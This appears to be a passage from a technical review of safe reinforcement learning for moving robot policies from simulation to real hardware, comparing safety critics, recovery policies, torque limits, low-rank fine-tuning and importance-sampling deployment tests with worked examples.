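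Missed danger could still have contributed. In a run that Li plots, the waypoint is 2 m ahead and the bin is on the way, so the robot spends much of the run inside the 1 m limit. A correct critic would give those states negative scores. The filter's threshold, which need not be zero, determines whether the filter should have been active for more than half the run.

Li could separate the two explanations by testing the old critic with the new actor, and the new critic with the old actor, on the same ten layouts. If most of the improvement came with the new actor, the critic's original scores were probably good enough. Comparing the critic's scores with the margins in the 157 recordings would be less conclusive, because the scores are based on the recovery policy steering after the first command, whereas a person steered in the recordings.

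### When updates hardly matter

An experiment in *Recovery RL* seems to suggest that updating the critic is unimportant. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their full method with two reduced versions in the simulated object extraction task. One skipped pretraining, and the other pretrained the critic and the recovery policy but froze both once the robot started its task. Performance dropped sharply without pretraining, but much less without the later updates.

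The pretraining data in this test came from the same simulated blocks and gripper that the robot later used, so the critic's next states were right from the start. The updates only had to adjust for the changing task policy and for situations missing from the pretraining data. The method worked well with as few as 1,000 pretraining transitions, which also suggests that little was left to learn.

After a move from simulation to hardware, the updates also have to replace simulated next states with real ones, so freezing the critic would probably do more harm. The experiment is good evidence for pretraining on data from the robot that will do the task. To test updates after transfer, an experiment would have to pretrain the critic under one set of physics and freeze it under another.

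### Pretraining a critic to adapt quickly

Luo and colleagues' method, MESA, is closer to such a test, since the robot's new dynamics are absent from the pretraining data. It pretrains the critic so that a little new data will correct it. The program has recorded transitions from several environments with different dynamics. For environment i, it takes a trial training step from the critic's current weights ψ,

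ψᵢ = ψ − α · ∇Lᵢ(ψ)

where Lᵢ is the critic's usual squared error on that environment's data and α is the size of the step. It then adjusts ψ to make the sum of the errors after the trial steps, L₁(ψ₁) + L₂(ψ₂) + …, as small as possible. Ordinary pretraining on the pooled data would minimise the errors before any step. The resulting critic may fit all the environments on average and still need many updates to fit a new one.

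In the new environment, the program gets a data set 10 to 100 times smaller than the earlier ones. It uses this data to fine-tune the critic and train a recovery policy, and both keep learning during the task, as in *Recovery RL*. The earlier data consist largely of violations, so the critic starts out too pessimistic, and its scores fall as it trains on the task policy's behaviour. Starting too pessimistic is safer than starting too optimistic, provided that the filter lets the robot move enough to collect this data.

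Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks, including navigation with altered dynamics and walking with disabled joints. It cut violations in the new environments by up to half, with similar task performance. In a maze with shifted gaps in the walls, a critic pretrained on pooled data needed noticeably more fine-tuning steps than MESA to adjust to the new gaps.

An engineer could use randomised simulators as the earlier environments and the robot as the new one, but Luo and colleagues did not try this, and their new environments came from the same family as the earlier ones. A critic trained to adapt to changes in mass and friction might help little on a robot whose errors come from sensor delay.

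### Identifying the dynamics instead of retraining

Fine-tuning changes the critic's weights, whereas Han and Feng adapt the critic to a new environment without changing its weights. They give it an extra input z, a short list of numbers that describes the current environment. An encoder network learns to estimate z from recent transitions during training in many randomised simulators. In a new environment, only this estimate changes, so the critic can give the same state and action a low score on one floor and a high score on another.

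Their bound on the policy's expected total cost is

expected cost ≤ limit + L · ε(N)

where ε(N) is the average error in the estimate of z after N real transitions and L is the steepest rate at which the cost changes with z. As data accumulate and the estimate improves, the permitted excess over the limit shrinks toward zero. If the error fell with the square root of N, for instance, four times as much data would halve the excess.

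With this approach, the robot can learn about danger without a single violation, because it could test its brakes far from any wall. On the laboratory floor it slows from 2 m/s to 1.80 m/s in the first 0.05 seconds, which implies a friction coefficient of 0.4. If its measurement of the change in speed is typically off by 0.05 m/s, one step gives the coefficient to within about 0.1, and 25 independent steps give it to within 0.02. That determines the stopping distance, 0.51 m, to within about 3 cm. A cost critic without the extra input would learn nothing from these tests, because all of them end safely.

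The guarantee depends on assumptions that can be checked only with real data. The real environment has to lie within the range of the simulated ones, and the policy has to stay within its limit whenever z is exact. If every simulated floor has a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 0.9, the encoder has not learned to recognize a floor with a coefficient of 0.4. The wet tile is a harder case because no value of z represents a hazard that all the simulators omit. The cost must also change smoothly with z, but the braking robot's cost does not do so at the critical distance.

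Han and Feng tested the method only in simulation, using new simulated environments in place of the real one. In their navigation task, domain randomisation alone gave an average cost of 35.92, against a limit of 10. Adding the encoder reduced the cost to 10.12. The full method, which also uses only the worst part of the predicted costs until it has enough data, reduced it to 8.86. The safer policies were less effective at the task, with an average reward of 49.59 for the full method and 83.17 for domain randomisation.

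They assume that the environment stays the same while the robot learns about it, and they leave a sudden change from dry to icy pavement for future work. After such a change, the estimate of z still describes the dry pavement when the robot takes its first step on ice.

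## What protects the robot while its critic is still wrong?

When a critic wrongly scores an action as safe, the filter lets the robot take it, and the resulting fall provides the data needed for fine-tuning. Overestimates of risk persist because the filter blocks the action, so the robot never records that it was harmless.

Engineers have several ways to make the necessary falls rarer or less harmful, and many systems combine them.

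| Protection | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures staged under human supervision | Staged failures resemble those in ordinary use | A person's time |
| Limits on force or speed | Less force or speed means less damage | Slower work, and no data on fast movement |
| A separate protective policy | It transfers to the robot better than the task policy does | Another policy to train, and interrupted practice |
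| Small policy updates | The starting policy is safe | Slower improvement |
| Testing a new policy on an old policy's data | The old policy is safe and sometimes acts as the new one would | A great deal of real data |

### Cheaper failures

Staging violations works well when the danger develops slowly. Thananjeyan and colleagues steered their surgical arm into 3D-printed obstacles. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a person drove the humanoid by remote control, and a violation did not require a collision. A real stumble is harder to stage gently, because a supervisor who catches the robot early also prevents the part of the fall that the critic has to learn.

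A speed limit also makes unplanned failures less damaging. Suppose the braking robot may drive at no more than 1 m/s during its first hours on the slippery floor. Its critic scores full braking from 0.1 m away as safe because the simulated robot stops in 0.064 m, but the real one needs 0.127 m and hits the wall at 0.46 m/s. When the robot braked from 2 m/s at 0.4 m away, it hit the wall at 0.93 m/s, with four times the energy. The slower crash reveals the same lack of grip, but the critic still has to extrapolate to 2 m/s, where it has no real data.

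Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, turned this idea into a rule for robot arms. They assume that damage can happen only during a violation and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T. If p is the share of time steps in violation and D is the damage the engineer will accept, the rule is

p · T ≤ D

After each batch of trials, the program measures p on the robot, adds a margin for how much p might rise, and sets T to D divided by that sum. The rule doesn't use a critic, so a critic's errors can't loosen it.

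One part of the margin is the probability that the policy asked for more torque than the old limit allowed, since a higher limit would let those torques through for the first time. The other part covers the policy update. The learning algorithm keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, below a constant δ. If the policy's actions follow a normal distribution whose spread stays the same, the share of probability that moves is

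1 − 2Φ(−√(δ/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the δ of 0.05 used for fine-tuning, this share is 12.6%, and the program assumes that all of it leads to violations. An arm in violation for 20% of time steps would therefore have a predicted p of at least 0.326. With D at 0.5, its torque limit would be at most 1.5 N·m.

Held and colleagues tested the rule in simulation, on an arm with masses and damping 10 to 100 times smaller than in training. Expected damage stayed within the limit with the full margin and exceeded it when they removed either part of the margin. They then fine-tuned a simulation-trained policy on a real PR2 robot, and all three runs stayed within the limit. In a separate test, the PR2 swirled a cup of almonds for about eight minutes at a time. Over five repeats, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits.

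The real arm, however, started without the intended protection. The method is supposed to begin with T below D, so that damage stays within the limit even if every time step is a violation. The real joints had so much friction that the researchers started T at 1.8 N·m, above D, which was 1.3 N·m. The first trials could stay within the limit only if fewer than 72% of time steps were violations, and nobody could have known in advance whether they would be.

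Torque limits are also poorly suited to walking. A legged robot may need a strong push to catch itself, so a low limit could cause a fall, and much of the damage in a fall comes from the robot's own weight.

### A policy trained only to stay safe

In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) use simulation to train a task policy, a protective policy meant mainly to keep the robot upright, and a safety estimator. The estimator predicts how safe the robot will be if it takes one step of the task policy and then follows the protective policy. A high value means safe, the reverse of a risk score.

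The thresholds from simulation may not fit a new environment, so the program searches for new ones. It starts with a threshold so strict that the protective policy is always in control, then relaxes it a little after each trial until the robot falls. It returns to the previous setting and repeats the procedure with a second threshold, which determines when the task policy gets control back. The robot falls at most twice during the whole search.

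All the tests were simulated. Three robots moved from one physics engine to another, with added delays of 8 to 50 milliseconds. The fourth, a Unitree A1, learned on flat ground and then had to climb steps with power-limited motors. It scored 1,282 on its task with this method and 475 with a single policy trained on randomised physics. A Bayesian search for the thresholds raised the score to 1,616 but caused an average of 10.3 failures.

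The method depends on the protective policy transferring better than the task policy. Yu and colleagues checked this on three of the robots. The protective policy kept them safe for an average of 75%, 100% and 97% of the maximum run length, compared with 15%, 30% and 17% for the task policy. Standing still probably depends less on exact friction and motor strength than running does. But the one-legged hopper, which averaged 75%, must sometimes have fallen even with the protective policy in full control.

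The limit of two falls applies only to the search. A single trial without a fall is consistent with a true fall rate of up to 95%, so the final thresholds may still be too loose.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a recovery policy protected a real four-legged robot while it practised tasks such as balancing on two legs. The recovery policy took over when the learning policy broke safety constraints, and the robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. In simulation, the method averaged 48.6% fewer falls than the comparison methods.

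### SLowRL: fine-tuning a small part of the policy

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, combine a recovery policy with a restriction on what fine-tuning can change. They start with a policy trained in simulation for a four-legged Unitree Go2 and freeze its weights. Beside each layer they add a low-rank adapter, a small trainable network whose output is added to the layer's own:

h = W₀x + BAx

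Here x is the layer's input and W₀ is its frozen weight matrix. At rank 1, the setting that worked best, B is a single column and A is a single row, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 frozen weights but only 512 trainable ones. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the behaviour it learned in simulation.

A safety filter monitors the robot's state, including its pitch and roll. If the filter predicts that these will leave the safe range, a recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable stance. The recovery policy was also trained in simulation, with varied mass, friction and external pushes. The engineers set the safe range by hand instead of using a learned safety critic.

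The table gives the average number of falls, collisions and similar failures during fine-tuning, over four runs per method.

| What fine-tuning changed | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no filter | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with filter and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 adapter, with filter and recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The filter and recovery policy cut failures by about half for the trot and three quarters for the jump. Restricting training to the adapter then removed most of the remaining failures. But the study has no run that uses the adapter without the filter, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed to SLowRL's low failure counts.

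The failure counts are uncertain. The paper's text gives 27 failures instead of 17.5 for the filtered jump and reports none for SLowRL, although the table lists two for the jump. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the failures happened on the real robot or in a second simulator. In the second simulator, SLowRL needed 38% less time than full fine-tuning to regain its original performance on the trot and 55% less on the jump. If its runs were also shorter, it had less time in which to fall.

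The clear hardware result measures performance, not safety. In 60 minutes on the real Go2, SLowRL raised the average reward for the jump from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same protection levelled off near −15. This shows that a small correction can improve a real robot's performance considerably.

A rank-1 adapter limits the directions in which the policy can change but not the size of the change. Its learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. The low failure counts therefore don't come from small steps in Held and colleagues' sense, and they offer no comparable bound on how quickly violations could increase.

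SLowRL also gives some evidence about simulation-trained critics, although the critic that helps train its policy predicts future reward instead of risk. When Daneshmand and colleagues froze this critic and adapted only the policy, learning failed to converge. The critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when they adapted both. They also report that learning the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because of "critic mismatch", meaning that the learned boundaries didn't match the real robot's contacts. A simulation-trained safety critic would have this problem, but they report no measurements of it.

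### When the protection is wrong too

A limit set by hand avoids the learned critic's errors but can still be wrong. Suppose a robot leans to one side and has to push itself upright from rest. Gravity's torque grows with the sine of the tilt, and the simulated motors can overcome it up to 30°. An engineer sets the filter to intervene at 25°, which leaves a 5° margin in simulation. If the real motors are 20% weaker, the robot can recover only up to 23.6°, so every intervention comes too late.

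This error is easier to find than a violation the critic missed, because the log shows an alarm followed by a fall. The engineer can lower the limit to 20°. But a jump needs more tilt than a trot, so a limit that protects the robot while it trots may interrupt every jump before the robot learns anything from it.

Recovery policies can fail even when they are trained with the right physics. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained its recovery policies for the same simulated robots that they protected. On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7% of interventions still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. Ant's recovery policy was trained with a strong penalty on large control signals, which limited how hard it could push.

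Physics that the simulator omits can both cause a stumble and make the recovery policy fail. If a robot stumbles in 10% of its runs and the recovery policy fails in 10% of stumbles, 1% of runs end in a fall. But if most stumbles happen when the battery is weak, and a weak battery makes half of the recoveries fail, the fall rate could approach 5%, which tests with a full battery would not reveal.

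Interventions also distort what the task policy learns. Some algorithms assume that the policy being trained chose every recorded action, which is false while the recovery policy is in control. *SafeExplorer* leaves those steps out of the policy's main update. A separate term trains the policy to copy actions only from successful recoveries, so that it learns to recover on its own.

With this method, Ant had 43 times fewer falls during training than with the same standard algorithm without a recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues set the size of the safe region by hand for each robot, and all their tests were simulated. The result shows that an imperfect recovery policy can still prevent most falls if it works much of the time on the robot that uses it.

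### Letting blocked actions back in

None of these protections corrects an overestimate. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address this with a method called SOOPER. It starts from a cautious policy, trained in simulation or on recorded data, and learns a model of the real dynamics as the robot moves. The robot may try a new action only while

cost so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d

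where d is the permitted total cost and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and then returns to the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty.

The earlier action had a true score of 0.12, but an overestimate of 0.10 put it above the limit of 0.2, so the robot could not try it. If that overestimate is an uncertainty penalty, and data from similar, permitted actions halve it, the score falls to 0.17 and the robot can try the action. SOOPER also rewards the robot for visiting uncertain situations, so the robot collects such data deliberately.

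Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and learning continued on the car. In five repeated experiments, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the reward rose to about twice that of the cautious policy. This is good evidence that a robot can become less cautious without first having a series of accidents.

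The guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real robot and that the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty estimate. As with SPiDR's penalty, the second assumption could fail on the wet tile if the model covers only dry floors.

### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

An engineer can also estimate a new policy's risk before it controls the robot. Suppose a trusted policy runs on 20% of trips and walks on the rest. In 1,000 trips, the robot falls 20 times while running and 8 times while walking. A new policy would run on half the trips, so it would run 2.5 times as often and walk 0.625 times as often. Its expected number of falls is 20 × 2.5 + 8 × 0.625 = 55, or 5.5% of trips, compared with 2.8% under the trusted policy.

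This calculation is called importance sampling. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, build a deployment test on it, which they call Dejavu. For a policy that acts many times per trip, the ratios multiply:

expected cost of new policy = E_old[Σ γ^t · w_t · c_t]

w_t = product of π_new(a_i | s_i) / π_old(a_i | s_i) over all steps i up to t

The dynamics don't appear in the weights because the floor and motors would be the same for both policies. The new policy can be trained in simulation, but its real cost is estimated entirely from the old policy's real trajectories.

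Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on this cost after each batch of trajectories and deploys the new policy once the bound is below the limit. The bound remains valid no matter how often the program checks it. Successive tests share a fixed allowance for error. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was meant to stay below 10%, with 2.5% of that reserved for the chance that the starting policy was already unsafe.

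The guarantee needs a safe starting policy, which the engineer can verify from that policy's real trajectories. The program must not train or choose the new policy using the data that will test it. Costs and weights must both have known maximums, and the maximum weight in the experiments was 2.72. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of 2.70, so the new policy has to stay close to the old one, and training includes a penalty for moving away from it.

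The program cuts back any weight above the maximum, which makes the estimated cost too low. If no weights were cut, the average weight would be 1. It was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three benchmarks, so the assumption that no weights are cut failed in all of them. Tangri and Calliess derive a limit on the resulting error. For the benchmark with an average of 0.80, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20 if the shortfall were the same at every step, while the permitted cost was only 5.

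The results were much better than that worst case. In separate evaluations of the deployed policies, Dejavu met the promised safety level in all three benchmarks, with 20 runs in each. The tasks were running under a speed limit, moving a small robot around hazards, and walking across a frozen lake. None used a physical robot; a second simulated environment stood in for reality. The training simulators were deliberately optimistic. On the lake, for example, the success setting was 50% in training and 30% to 40% in the test environment.

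Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed safe, and Dejavu earned more reward. An older testing method was also safe but barely improved on the starting policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which makes small updates directly in the target environment, earned the most reward, but the small updates alone did not stop it from often deploying policies that exceeded the cost limit.

A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed without reducing safety, because it produces policies whose real costs are close to or above the limit. For the running robot, the paper's formula implies that the first test would need at least 850 trajectories on average to approve a policy whose true cost is half the limit, and at least 2,100 for one at 80% of the limit. Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps per run on this benchmark, which a real robot taking 50 steps per second would need 53 hours to collect.

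Dejavu also can't approve a looser safety filter from ordinary data. The log contains no outcomes for actions the old filter blocks, so their weights would be infinite. Letting a random tenth of them through, as in the earlier method for counting false alarms, would not be enough, because a new filter that always allowed them would have a weight of 10 after one such action, far above the maximum of 2.72.
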